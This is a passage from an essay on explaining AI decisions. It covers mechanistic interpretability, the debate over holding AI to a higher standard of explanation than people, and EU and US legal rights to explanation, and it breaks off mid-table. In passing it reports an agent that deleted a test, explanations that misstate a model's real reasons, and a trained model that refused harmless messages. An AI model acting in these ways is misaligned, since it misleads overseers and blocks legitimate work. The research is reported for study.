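The output, *p* − 2*q*, is 0 for no flags, 1 for one flag and 2 − 2 = 0 for both, as it should be. One engineer says the network counts the flags and subtracts 2 if both are present. Her colleague defines a third number, *r* = *p* − *q*, which is 1 if at least one flag is present and 0 otherwise. He says the network checks whether at least one flag is present and whether both are, and refuses if at least one is present but not both. In his terms the output is *r* − *q*, which equals *p* − 2*q*.

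They intervene to settle the matter. They take an application with both flags, so that *p* = 2 and *q* = 1, and switch off the part they both call "both flags present".

- She predicts that if they set *q* to 0 and keep the count at 2, the output will be 2. They try it, and the output is 2.
- He predicts that if they set *q* to 0 and keep "at least one flag" at 1, the output will be 1. To keep *r* at 1, they also have to lower *p* to 1. The output is then 1 − 0 = 1.

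Both predictions are correct. The engineers disagree about what to hold fixed, and the network can't settle that for them.

Researchers use the theory of *causal abstraction* to say when a simple algorithm correctly describes a network. Roughly, each variable in the algorithm must correspond to some part of the network, and changing the variable must have the same effect as changing that part. In the version Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe, the parts are separate groups of components. This would rule out the colleague's account, because *r* is a mixture of *p* and *q*. But large networks seem to spread each concept over many neurons and use each neuron for many concepts. A rule against mixtures would probably exclude most of the features researchers have found useful, including Haiku's.

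*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that explanations of a network's behaviour were not unique in any of the ways tested. Some methods first find a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour and then work out what it does. With these methods, several parts could reproduce the same behaviour, and the same part had several interpretations. Other methods start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. With these, several algorithms passed the causal tests, and one algorithm could match different parts of the network. So when one explanation passes an intervention test, a different one may pass too.

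How much this matters depends on how the explanations differ. The two engineers can translate each other's accounts with *r* = *p* − *q*, much as we can convert between Celsius and Fahrenheit, so it would be odd to say that one of them is wrong about the network. The two teams' mechanisms are a bigger worry because they contradict each other and can't both be true. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* asks whether an explanation needs to be unique. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a trained network does have a unique ideal explanation, in terms of the structures it has learned. Even if they are right, researchers still need some way to recognise that explanation.

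*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) presents an algorithm that estimates whether two models share the same interpretation, without first producing one. This could help a bank judge whether an explanation of last year's network still applies to this year's, but not whether the explanation was right to begin with.

### Which "why" does a mechanism answer?

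In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which we can study any system that processes information. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply these levels to neural networks, and the levels also fit our two examples.

| Level | What it covers | Joint loans | 36 + 59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | The goal, and why it is appropriate | Catch applications that contradict themselves | Give the correct sum |
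| Algorithmic | The representations and steps | Count the flags, and subtract 2 if both are present | Estimate the size, find the last digit and combine them |
| Implementation | The physical process | Arithmetic on the bank's computer chips | Arithmetic on Anthropic's computer chips |

Engineers know almost everything about the lowest level, but this hardly helps them understand the network. Mechanistic interpretability is mainly an attempt to fill in the middle level. It explains, for example, why Haiku produced 95 when the rough estimate was 92, or why it answers 98 when someone tampers with it.

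The woman who ticked the box for a joint loan is asking about the top level. "You applied for a joint loan but named only one borrower" is a good answer. The engineers' disagreement over whether the network counts flags or checks for at least one makes no difference to her. LIME's formula correctly predicts the effect of changing either flag, but it is less useful to her than this answer because it doesn't show that her two answers on the form conflict.

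But a mechanism alone won't provide that sentence. The network's arithmetic doesn't show what the flags stand for or why the bank objects to contradictions, just as the lending formula didn't show why a missed payment counts for 3. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that mechanistic explanations cover a single model, so they may leave out much of a larger system, such as the agent that deleted a test.

Tracing can still show that a top-level answer is incomplete. Suppose an engineer finds a feature for the applicant's religion that feeds into *p*, and suppressing it turns some refusals into approvals. For those applicants, the contradiction in the file was at most part of the reason for the refusal.

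## Should AI systems be held to a higher standard of explanation than people?

A bank that asks engineers to search its network for a feature that represents religion is applying a higher standard of explanation to the network than to its loan officers. An officer who refuses a loan writes a sentence or two in the file, and nobody examines her brain to check whether what she wrote is true. The bank might well ask why the standard should be higher for its network.

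Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, think it shouldn't have to. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out their reasoning like this:

1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If they are, it is a mistake to demand that opaque AI systems be more transparent.
3. Therefore, it is a mistake to demand that opaque AI systems be more transparent.

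Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, calls this the *equal opacity argument*. A system is opaque in this sense if nobody can give a complete, understandable account of how it gets from input to output.

Zerilli and colleagues argue that people are opaque, citing research on bias and on people's mistaken accounts of their own motives. They also give examples from the courts. A judge may settle on a fair outcome, fail to find a precedent for it, and keep searching the case law until something fits. She can also list the factors behind a sentence without knowing how she decided how much weight to give each.

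The argument that people and AI systems should meet the same standard if they are equally transparent rests on consistency. We let people decide about bail and loans even though they can't fully explain how they decide. Zerilli and colleagues hold that the standard should depend on how much is at stake, not on who or what is deciding.

They support a right to explanation, and they want explanations of AI decisions to take Dennett's intentional stance, as everyday explanations of people do, instead of describing a network's internal workings. If we ask why Mary stayed at home on Saturday, a good answer is that she overspent last week and is saving for a house. Even a complete list of the states of her neurons would be a worse answer. In one of their examples, a car insurer tells a driver which facts raised or lowered her predicted risk. It could also tell her that she would have got the lowest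 price if no more than 10% of her driving had been at night.

The insurer's message is useful, but it mentions no belief or goal and looks much like LIME's output, so it can be plausible without being faithful. In *Justifiability and AI*, Savulescu, Babic and Cohen argue that tools that approximate a network after the fact are presented as giving its motivating reasons but give normative ones at most. *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability* replies that only the quality of the justifying reasons matters, because we can't see people's real motivations either. Good justifying reasons may be enough if we only want to know whether a decision was a good one. They aren't enough for the applicant whose loan officer gave an excellent justification but discriminated against him because of his accent.

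### Giving a reason as a commitment

Peters rejects the claim that AI systems are always at least as transparent as people. He accepts that people often misreport why they decided something, but he thinks the comparison overlooks how giving a reason can change a person's later behaviour, an effect philosophers call *mindshaping*. Suppose a recruiter rejects a candidate because of his age but says he lacked experience. If she hires someone equally inexperienced the next day, her colleagues will accuse her of inconsistency, so she will probably start to take experience seriously, and her explanation may become true of later decisions.

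Peters cites two follow-ups to the choice-blindness experiments. In one, people who had defended a photograph they hadn't chosen later saw the same pair again and chose the one they had defended. In the other, Thomas Strandberg and colleagues asked people to rate a political statement, then led some of them to believe that they had agreed with the opposite claim. Many accepted this and gave reasons for that claim. The change in their opinions lasted at least a week, especially among those who had given reasons.

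By contrast, he imagines a system that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. The system relies on ethnicity, but a separate program that explains its predictions wrongly cites age, which is correlated with ethnicity in the records. The explaining program has no influence on the system, so the explanation will stay wrong until a programmer notices. A person who wrongly cited age would be under pressure to start basing their predictions on age.

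The experiments suggest that a mistaken report can change what people choose later. It is less clear whether people then apply the reason they gave, because participants saw the same photographs or answered the same political questions again. To match the recruiter, someone who claimed to like a woman's dark hair would also have to start preferring dark-haired women in new pairs of photographs.

Peters also infers that people usually act consistently with the reasons they give, because otherwise we would hear many more complaints about inconsistency. But people have to compare decisions before they can complain, and few people see more than one of a loan officer's files. Baer and Schnall needed a bank's log to detect the lunchtime dip in approvals.

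A commitment also does little for the rejected candidate, who wanted to know why he didn't get the job. Peters agrees that nobody can change the cause of a past decision and claims only that people are sometimes more transparent than AI systems. The experiments with homes and films may be better evidence for that claim, because participants' reports of what they had weighed were far more accurate than experts expected.

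### Training a model to keep its word

The programs Peters had in mind explain a separate system and can't alter it. A language model can explain its own behaviour, so training can change its explanations to match its behaviour, or its behaviour to match its explanations.

In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tried two ways of making Llama 3.1 8B's stated rules and its behaviour agree. They asked the model to write rules for how it handles certain kinds of request. It wrote that it wouldn't respond to requests involving discrimination, but complied when a user wanted an argument for ignoring non-Western thinkers. Training could make it refuse, as its rule required, or make it write a rule that described what it did.

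The table shows the results, with the gain in predictions on Mayne and colleagues' scale, where 1 is perfect.

| What the training changed | Harmful requests that succeeded | Gain in predictions | Refusals when the rule implied a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15% | −0.09 | 36% |
| Behaviour | 0.5% | −0.29 | 62% |
| Explanations | Between 0.5% and 15% | 0.81 | 92% |
| Both | 3.5% | 0.66 | 91% |

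Training the model's behaviour is most like the recruiter starting to act on her stated reason. It made the model much safer and brought its behaviour somewhat closer to its rules, but the rules stayed vague, and an observer predicted the behaviour better without them. Changing the explanations produced most of the gain in predictability. The safer model also refused 10% of ordinary harmless messages, up from 1%.

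Giving an explanation commits the recruiter to it, but the researchers had to train the model to act consistently with its explanations. If a bank's model outputs an explanation citing one applicant's missed payments as the deciding factor, that explanation doesn't affect tomorrow's applications unless someone feeds it back in.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that a model's explanations can follow changes in its behaviour, which would be more useful to the applicant. They trained a model to state how its answer would change without a certain cue, using examples that described an earlier version of itself. Its behaviour drifted during training. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model described the new behaviour in 63% to 82% of cases, depending on the task. This happened only when the researchers also kept the behaviour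 from drifting very far.

The gap that Peters saw between AI systems and their explanations is no longer inevitable. But closing it takes deliberate training, and an applicant can't tell from an explanation whether the system has had that training.

### Judges, solicitors and appeals

Even if individual people are as opaque as neural networks, they rarely decide alone. The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure argues that institutions make up for the limits of individual minds through review, appeal and public argument. A judge may not know what led her to a decision, but she has to give reasons, which others can challenge and a higher court can reject. Maclure concludes that organisations that automate decisions about people's rights and opportunities should have a legal duty to show that they can explain and justify those decisions.

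*Metarules, Judgment and the Algorithmic Future of Financial Regulation in the UK* gives the example of a solicitor whose clients often follow her advice without hearing all the reasoning behind it. She works under professional rules, however, and is prepared to justify the advice if asked. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* adds that we can sometimes find an explanation that the decision-maker couldn't have given. Someone who knows a bank's customs and the prejudices of its town might work out why its officers distrust a certain accent, even if none of the officers could explain it.

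Zerilli and colleagues have less confidence in institutions. Appeals often require a court's permission and leave much of a judge's discretion untouched. Requiring reasons doesn't guarantee good ones either. In a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, people were more willing to let someone jump the queue for a photocopier if the request ended with "because I have to make copies", which is hardly a reason. Zerilli and colleagues also think it unfair to compare a single machine with a group of people.

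That last point seems right, but it supports Maclure's position too. A bank can subject its network to institutional checks, with regular audits and an employee who hears appeals, but that employee needs something to review. If the file contains only a score and the word "refused", she can decide the case from scratch, but she can't tell where the network went wrong or whether it will repeat the mistake.

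### Familiar and unfamiliar minds

Hill grants that AI systems may be as transparent as people, but denies that this justifies holding both to the same standard. He worries about what the opaque part might contain. Human minds evolved slowly in similar environments and work in much the same way from one person to the next, whereas AI systems change quickly and developers build them from very different data for different purposes.

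Hill takes one example from Nick Bostrom, who worries about an AI system that carries out its instructions by turning the universe into paper clips. No human decision-maker will do that, however little people know about their own motives. Hill's other example is discrimination. People will go on being racist in predictable ways, but AI systems may invent new ways and hide them better. Being able to give plausible, human-sounding reasons makes this worse, because the reasons can disguise what would otherwise alarm us.

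Hill doesn't regard this as a double standard. He thinks that if new kinds of human beings appeared who varied as much and changed as fast as AI systems, we shouldn't entrust our decisions to them either.

Less exotic cases support him. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, mentions Tesla cars that slowed down on the motorway because their software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, an error that even a very tired driver is unlikely to make. In the loan experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 favoured applicants from minority religions, so an auditor who looked only for the usual prejudice against them could have missed the effect.

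But human minds are less uniform than Hill suggests. The people who chose between homes and films differed widely in how they decided and in how well they could report it. Familiar prejudices also do plenty of harm. And if the danger is strange behaviour, wider testing might reduce it as much as explanations would, or the bank could choose not to use the system for certain decisions. Hill's argument is most effective against Zerilli and colleagues' proposal, since an explanation that merely resembles a person's doesn't protect us from a system that works differently from a person.

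### A crashed plane and a picture of a dog

Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend a double standard directly, with two arguments that apply in different situations.

One argument for a higher standard applies when the details of a system's design matter and engineers can find them out. Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max 8, crashed and killed 189 people. A system that adjusted the plane's angle relied heavily on one sensor, and when that sensor malfunctioned, the system pushed the nose down. From the intentional stance, we could say the system believed that the plane was climbing and decided to correct this. That description fits, but nobody could use it to prevent another crash. Engineers had to know that a single faulty sensor could cause the system to push the nose down.

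We sometimes explain human behaviour by its physical cause instead of the person's intentions. If a neurological disorder makes someone swear at strangers, we cite the disorder and not a desire to insult them. But we can seldom explain a person's decision this way, because we don't know enough about how brains give rise to beliefs and intentions. Engineers know more about how a machine works. They also chose its design and can change it, so they bear more responsibility for what it does. Günther and Kasirzadeh say that even Zerilli and colleagues want any decision-maker to be as transparent as it can be without giving up too much else. Machines can be made more transparent than people, so Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that machines should by default meet a higher standard. They allow exceptions, for example if the higher standard would prevent a breakthrough by a powerful but opaque system.

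Their other argument concerns networks to which we can't attribute beliefs even when nothing has gone wrong. Suppose a network detects dogs in pictures from 1,200 numbers that represent the colours of pixels, and one of the decisive quantities is

*x*₁⁷ × (1 ÷ *x*₂³) × *x*₄ × ∛*x*₅

This may be an excellent sign of a dog, but it doesn't correspond to any belief we could put into words. Crediting the network with the belief that the colour of pixel 2 matters wouldn't help us predict what it will do, because that colour may make no difference in the next picture. So by Dennett's own standard, the intentional stance doesn't apply. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that we have to fall back on an explanation of the network's design.

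The plane crash example is convincing, at least for the investigators, but the dog example is less so. If nobody can interpret the quantity, an account of the design that includes it is like the engineer's notebook of invented symbols, accurate but no help to most people. One could also conclude that such a network shouldn't make decisions that need explaining. Researchers have also found many features in language models that people can interpret, like the ones for Texas in Claude 3.5 Haiku, so fewer networks may be as hard to interpret as this one.

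### Is accuracy enough?

Defenders of opaque systems also reply that accuracy may matter more than explanation, an argument that has been especially influential in medicine. Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors have often used treatments that work without understanding why they work. As Buijsman reports the argument, a rule that puts explanation ahead of accuracy can harm patients, because doctors will miss some diseases and order unnecessary tests. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma similarly hold that a doctor can be justified in trusting a dose of chemotherapy because a reliable system recommended it. They would still reject a program that rated people's criminality from photographs of their faces, even if it did well on a test, because experts know that faces are no guide to criminality.

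*Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that critics also call explainability requirements ad hoc, because doctors' own decisions are often opaque. The physicians who couldn't justify their own rules to Clancey are an example. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviews 34 publications on whether AI in medicine must be explainable and finds neither a consensus nor a trend over time.

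Peters thinks the comparison with doctors leaves out where doctors' intuitions come from. A doctor may have learned a rule along with the reasons for it, then forgotten the reasons after following it for twenty years. Her judgement is now opaque, but other doctors once examined the rule and thought it sound. A network that finds a correlation by itself has no such history. Peters admits that professions also hand down prejudices this way. A careful trial can also make up for a missing history, as it does for a drug that works for unknown reasons. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) even suggests that scientists may be asking too much if they require full transparency before trusting an AI system, since all empirical science involves some risk of error.

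A high standard can also keep a better system out of use. In 2018 a committee of the UK House of Lords opposed deploying any AI system that substantially affects people's lives unless it could fully explain its decisions, even if that meant a delay. Zerilli and colleagues object that such a rule could exclude deep networks from the fields that would gain most from them, while the people working in those fields don't meet the standard either. The Psychologist quotes researchers who warn that stricter standards for "inscrutable yet more accurate" algorithms might harm society. It adds that "yet more accurate" is an important qualification, because someone has to provide clear evidence that the algorithms are more accurate.

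Buijsman argues that greater accuracy isn't enough even for someone who cares only about results, because in high-stakes settings a person usually makes the final decision. In one study he describes, people trying to spot deceptive hotel reviews were right 55.5% of the time on their own. With advice from a system that was right 86% of the time, they were right 53.9% of the time, because they kept their first answer in 72% of the cases where the system disagreed with them. Other people trust a system too much. When 181 professional recruiters evaluated 44 job candidates, those with an 85% accurate system did worse than those with a 75% accurate one, apparently because they made less effort.

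Explanations may not solve this problem. Buijsman admits that showing people lists of important features, similar to LIME's, has made little or no difference to how well they use a system's advice. Such lists don't help people predict the system's outputs either, so they may not be very good explanations. But in a few studies, explanations that made an answer easier to check reduced excessive trust.

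Buijsman also concedes that if an opaque system still leads to better results, nobody can object to its results. The systems in these studies were also weaker than today's. A bank could avoid both problems by letting an accurate network decide alone, but then nobody would check individual decisions for mistakes.

He would rather use opaque systems differently. An insurer can let a network approve some claims and send the rest to employees, who evaluate them without its help. Nobody needs to contest an approval, and every rejection comes from a person who can explain it. Similarly, a network can suggest which tests would show whether a patient has sepsis, and doctors can then use the results to explain their diagnosis.

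This is a sensible way to use a network that nobody understands, but it still leaves some decisions that might need explaining. If the insurer's network sent more claims from one district to the employees, people there would wait longer for their money, and no employee could tell them why.

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, also thinks that the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not on who makes it. Someone refused a loan is owed an explanation whether a person or a program refused it, while many low-risk uses of AI don't call for one. Robbins would keep opaque systems away from any decision that needs explaining. He argues that an explanation helps only if we already know which considerations are acceptable, in which case we can write an ordinary program without machine learning.

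That last step doesn't seem to follow. A bank may know that it can consider income and missed payments but not religion, without knowing how much weight to give the first two. It could learn the weights from its records and still check that religion has no influence.

### What the explanation is for

The standard also depends on what people want to do with an explanation. An applicant who wants to contest a bank's refusal needs to know which facts counted against him and how the bank reasoned from them. Zerilli and colleagues are right that he has little use for the network's internal workings. But the explanation has to be faithful, because he can't challenge a factor that it leaves out.

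We should expect a loan officer's explanation to be as faithful as a neural network's. But the network is easier to test, so it is reasonable to ask for better evidence that its explanation is true, even if both explanations take the same form. An applicant who suspects discrimination will learn more from comparing many decisions than from a single explanation. Buijsman reports that the philosopher Maya Krishnan makes this point in defence of opaque systems. It applies to people as well, so equal standards might mean asking more of loan officers. A bank could, for instance, test them with invented files that differ only in the applicant's religion.

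Correcting an error often takes a different kind of explanation. If a loan officer has misunderstood a rule, her manager can tell her so. A manager who knows that a network "believes" something false still has to find out what to change, and the fault may be in a sensor or the training data. When Claude Opus 4.6 answered English messages in Russian, saying that it believed the user spoke Russian wouldn't have led anyone to the badly translated training examples that caused the error. For this purpose, Günther and Kasirzadeh's higher standard is justified, although Buijsman points out that engineers have few ways to repair a network besides retraining it. Adjusting its internal parts can have unintended effects.

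To assign responsibility, we need an explanation that identifies the people responsible. A loan officer's reason affects how much we blame her, but nobody can dismiss or fine a network. Zerilli and colleagues don't think this justifies a higher standard, because we punish people to discourage them from acting on bad motives, which machines don't have. That may be true of the network, but people chose its training data and decided to let it refuse loans. The bank can keep a record of those choices even if the network remains opaque. Understanding the network itself matters more if an employee has to approve its decisions. Robbins says the purpose of explanations is to let people accept, disregard, challenge or overrule a system's decision. An employee who approves refusals without knowing what they depend on could take the blame for decisions she had no real control over.

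Predicting behaviour in new conditions is the most demanding use of an explanation. Suppose a fault at another bank causes thousands of people to miss a payment on the same day. If a loan officer has told us that she refuses people who miss three payments, we can guess that she won't count this one, because we know how people usually think about bad luck. We can't assume that a network would make the same exception, even if it gave the same explanation in the same words. Pres and colleagues trained their model's explanations only on behaviour that came up during training, and they warn that such explanations may miss rare behaviour. They also didn't test the explanations on hostile requests. Hill's argument is strongest here. After such a fault, the bank would need to test the network on files with the extra missed payment, or find out how the network uses the payment record, before relying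 on it.

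## What explanations do the law and the public demand?

A bank can choose how thoroughly to test its neural network, but the law determines part of what it must tell the applicants it turns down. Long before banks used neural networks, courts and legislatures had to decide what kind of explanation officials must give people whose requests they refuse.

### What officials have to state

Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, mentions two justifications in UK common law for making officials give reasons. Reasons help other people predict how the same body will decide in future, and they help the person who lost find out whether she has grounds for an appeal. UK employers must also give reasons for a dismissal if the employee asks. In the United States, a government agency that proposes a new rule publishes a notice setting out why the rule is needed, the agency's authority to make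 it and the arguments for it, so that the public can comment.

An official who refuses a benefit can meet a duty like this by stating the rule she applied and the facts that bring the case under it. A court or tribunal can then check, without needing to know what went through her mind, whether she used the right rule, had the facts right and drew a conclusion that follows from them.

Courts are reluctant to ask officials how they reached their decisions. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the US Supreme Court held that lawyers should not have questioned the Secretary of Agriculture about how he had reached a decision on stockyard fees. It compared him to a judge, who may not be questioned in this way. But there are exceptions. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Secretary of Commerce said he wanted a citizenship question on the census to help enforce the Voting Rights Act.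 The Supreme Court concluded from the records of the decision that this reason was contrived, and sent the matter back to his department.

In the terms used earlier, courts normally review an official's normative reasons and look into her motivating reasons only when something seems wrong. Vredenburgh gives two arguments for this approach. The first is that knowing the general rule is often enough to find a mistake. An algorithm that the Australian government used to detect overpaid benefits assumed that everyone earned their income evenly across the year. Suppose a woman earned $26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits. The algorithm would treat her as having earned $1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights, including those in which she earned nothing, and could send her a bill. Once she knows the method, she can show that the bill is wrong without knowing anything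 else about how her case was handled.

The other argument is that a single decision rarely reveals discrimination, so US employment regulators look for patterns. As a rough guide, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission checks whether an employer hires people from a protected group at 80% or less of the rate for the group with the highest rate. If a firm hires 50 of 100 applicants from one group and 35 of 100 from another, the second rate is 70% of the first, and the firm may have to justify how it hires. The loan officer who disliked an applicant's accent could defend her decision if he appealed, but a comparison of all her decisions might reveal discrimination.

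### Ten euros a month

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a leading European case on explaining automated decisions, began when a phone company refused a €10-a-month mobile contract to a woman identified as CK. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked how it had reached that rating, the agency said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and claimed that everything else was a trade secret. The score it sent her indicated very good credit, which made the refusal harder to understand.

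An Austrian court found in 2019 that the agency had not told CK enough, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce that decision, thought the agency had done its duty. CK went back to court. The court's expert thought she should get the data the agency had used, the formula, the value it had assigned her for each factor and the ranges within which people got the same value. The expert thought she should also get a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

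CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect them. The phone company made the final decision in this case. But under a 2023 ruling, explained in Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it.

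The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The main purpose of this right is to let people contest a decision, so the explanation must be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. But a complicated process doesn't excuse a company from explaining its decision.

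The explanation must be faithful and the applicant must be able to follow it, so technical notes that only an engineer could understand are not enough. The agency's remark about equal weighting was easy to understand, but it did not explain how CK came to be rated a bad risk. The Court held that if the assessment behind the refusal differed from the one CK was shown, the agency must explain the difference.

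The Court also suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have led to a different result, as in the counterfactual letter described at the beginning. Such a letter can be true and still leave out a factor that affected the decision. Suppose a bank uses the lending rule but secretly deducts one point from applicants of a certain religion. A member of that religion with an income of 4.5 and three missed payments scores 9 − 9 − 1 = −1, and the bank refuses her. It writes that she would have got the loan with only two missed payments. That is true, since her score would have been 9 − 6 − 1 = 2. But she would also have got it with three missed payments if she had belonged to another religion, because her score would have been zero, which is enough.

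The ruling offers some protection against such letters, because the explanation must also make clear which of a person's data the company used. The applicant still has to trust that the list is complete. The Court did not adopt the expert's proposal that CK should see other people's scores. If a company believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the applicant may see. Austria could not keep a law that generally denied people access when it would put a trade secret at risk.

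This resembles the way courts review officials, because someone with authority checks the decision on behalf of the person affected. But while a judge can assess an official's stated reasons by reading them, a regulator will probably have to test a program to find out whether an explanation describes what the program "actually applied".

### A right that arrived before its definitions

The EU's AI Act contains a second right to explanation, in Article 86. According to the text in RGPD's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, Article 86 covers decisions that an organisation makes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk AI systems, so it can apply even when an employee makes the final decision. The Act lists systems that assess people's credit as high-risk. Someone who believes such a decision has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for a clear and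 meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, at least formally. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed many of the Act's other rules. The rules that classify credit systems and others on the list as high-risk, and set duties for the companies that make and use them, now start on 2 December 2027. The regulation did not amend Article 86, and the updated Act in EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* keeps the general starting date of 2 August 2026. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* also says that obligations the amendments don't address keep their original dates.

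A refused applicant can already ask for an explanation, but a bank might reply that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply. She may also not know that the bank used such a system, because the duty to tell her is among the postponed rules, but the GDPR separately requires companies to disclose fully automated decisions. The Act covers high-risk systems that were in use before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030. A bank that keeps its present model unchanged could therefore argue that Article 86 never applies to it.

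Even without these complications, AlgoSoc expected the article to have limited practical effect, because it covers only high-risk systems and overlaps with the right in the GDPR. The European consumer organisation BEUC had campaigned for the article. In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026), BEUC insists that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

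American lenders have long had to give people the "principal reasons" for refusing them credit, whether an employee or a program made the decision. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires these reasons to be specific, so a lender can't just say that someone's score was too low. Under the official commentary, the lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, a lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the applicant had moved too recently.

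The applicant can use such a notice to see which part of her file to check for errors. It helps her less in deciding what to do next, because it doesn't have to include how much would need to change. Short lists of reasons also fit some systems badly. In the network that checks joint loans, for example, neither answer on the form is a reason for refusal by itself.

### What an explanation lets people do

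Vredenburgh argues that people would have a moral right to explanations even if no law required them. She compares people subject to opaque decisions with Josef K. in Kafka's novel *The Trial*, who is arrested and eventually executed without learning the rules or the charge against him, so he can't follow the rules or contest the verdict.

He lacks the capacity for *informed self-advocacy*, which is the ability to influence the rules, plan his life around them, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. Vredenburgh thinks an institution must make this possible if it has power over people and they can't realistically avoid it. Her argument applies to opaque bureaucracies as much as to algorithms, and one of her examples involves both. In 2009, Washington, D.C. introduced a model called IMPACT to evaluate teachers, and teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to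 explain why.

The explanation people need depends on what they are trying to do. To contest a decision or comment on a rule, they need to know the rule and the main normative reasons for it. To improve their prospects, they need to know what generally causes good outcomes, such as repaying a loan, which may differ from what would change a particular model's output. If a model happened to score people with landline telephones higher, a counterfactual explanation could truthfully tell a rejected applicant that having a landline would have got her the loan, even though installing one would not help her repay it.

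Vredenburgh argues that evidence of unfairness is not enough, citing the case of Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and kept failing to get low-skilled jobs he was qualified for. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, recognised that this might be illegal discrimination and filed a complaint. Most people don't have such a father, and "red" would have meant little to them. Vredenburgh therefore wants institutions to provide free experts, like the caseworkers at welfare offices who can tell people which form they forgot to sign.

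Vredenburgh also has to show that the right would not be too burdensome. She would require only a high-level description of the rules, and for complex networks she would accept a simpler model that imitates the network. Rudin's objection to surrogates applies here, because the simpler model may follow a rule that the network doesn't. Vredenburgh accepts that a misleading model can give people an illusion of understanding. When a great deal is at stake and a decision imposes a harm or withholds something people are entitled to, she would rule out procedures so opaque that people can't learn how to comply with them. Ruling out those procedures seems better than offering a surrogate, since nobody can successfully contest a decision by challenging a rule that the bank didn't use.

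Cordasco and Véliz argued in 2026 that self-advocacy can't support a general right to explanation. To be useful for self-advocacy, an explanation must be true and others must be able to check it. But some decisions have no fixed criteria, and the decision-maker has to discover what matters along the way. This might be true of an editor looking for original novels, who would probably choose worse books if she could choose only on grounds that she could state and others could verify. Cordasco and Véliz think the same conflict arises for AI systems. They say that where people are owed a full explanation, the grounds are legality, fairness and trust.

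This is a good reason not to demand full explanations of everything. It matters less for ordinary lending, where banks know broadly what they are looking for, and more if a bank hopes its network will discover signs of a good borrower that nobody has thought of.

### Asking a cloud why it rained

People want explanations of automated decisions so that they can check them for fairness, protect their own interests and judge whether a system harms society. Taylor (2023) argues in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* that these purposes sometimes require reasons that an automated system doesn't have.

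Suppose a bank refuses someone a mortgage and tells her that her lack of a long-term loan history made the difference. By Woodward's test this is a good explanation, and it might help her next application. But to judge whether the decision was fair, she has to know why loan history matters. It might be a sign of responsible borrowing or only of wealth. If a person had made the decision, we would settle this by asking for their reasons. Taylor thinks that asking an automated system for its reasons is as misguided as asking a cloud why it rained on you.

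The comparison fits a credit-scoring formula better than it fits a coding agent, which on some views does act for reasons. But the applicant can ask the bank for its reasons. Taylor considers this reply and objects that companies often keep their reasons secret too. That is true, but the law can do something about it, as the ruling for CK shows.

The case is harder when a network learned from past records to use loan history, and nobody at the bank decided that it should count. There may then be no motivating reason to disclose. The bank can still say why it thinks loan history is an acceptable basis for refusing a mortgage, and the applicant can dispute that. Courts usually require no more of an official. Taylor's difficulty is therefore most serious for those who want a machine to give the kind of psychological explanation that the law seldom requires of people. The bank does need to know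 that its network uses loan history, or it may defend the wrong factor.

Taylor also objects that in complex systems it may be impossible to identify, in a form people can use, what made the difference, and that a right to explanation would subject banks to far more scrutiny than bank managers ever faced. Taylor recommends judging automated systems mainly by their outcomes, for example by whether they consistently favour the rich. That would catch some injustices that no individual explanation reveals, but CK would still not know why she couldn't have a €10 phone contract. Taylor admits that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes would protect people's control over their own lives.

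### Accurate or explainable?

In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) asked people without expertise in AI how much they cared about explanations. The seven studies had 2,475 participants in total. Participants rated importance from 1 ("not at all important") to 5 ("extremely important").

| Participants | What they judged | Result |
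|---|---|---|
| 170 in the US | Explanations for 20 uses of AI | Median of 5 for parole reviews, 3 for political news and 2 for organising pictures |
| 258, representative of the US | The same uses | Mean of 3.70 |
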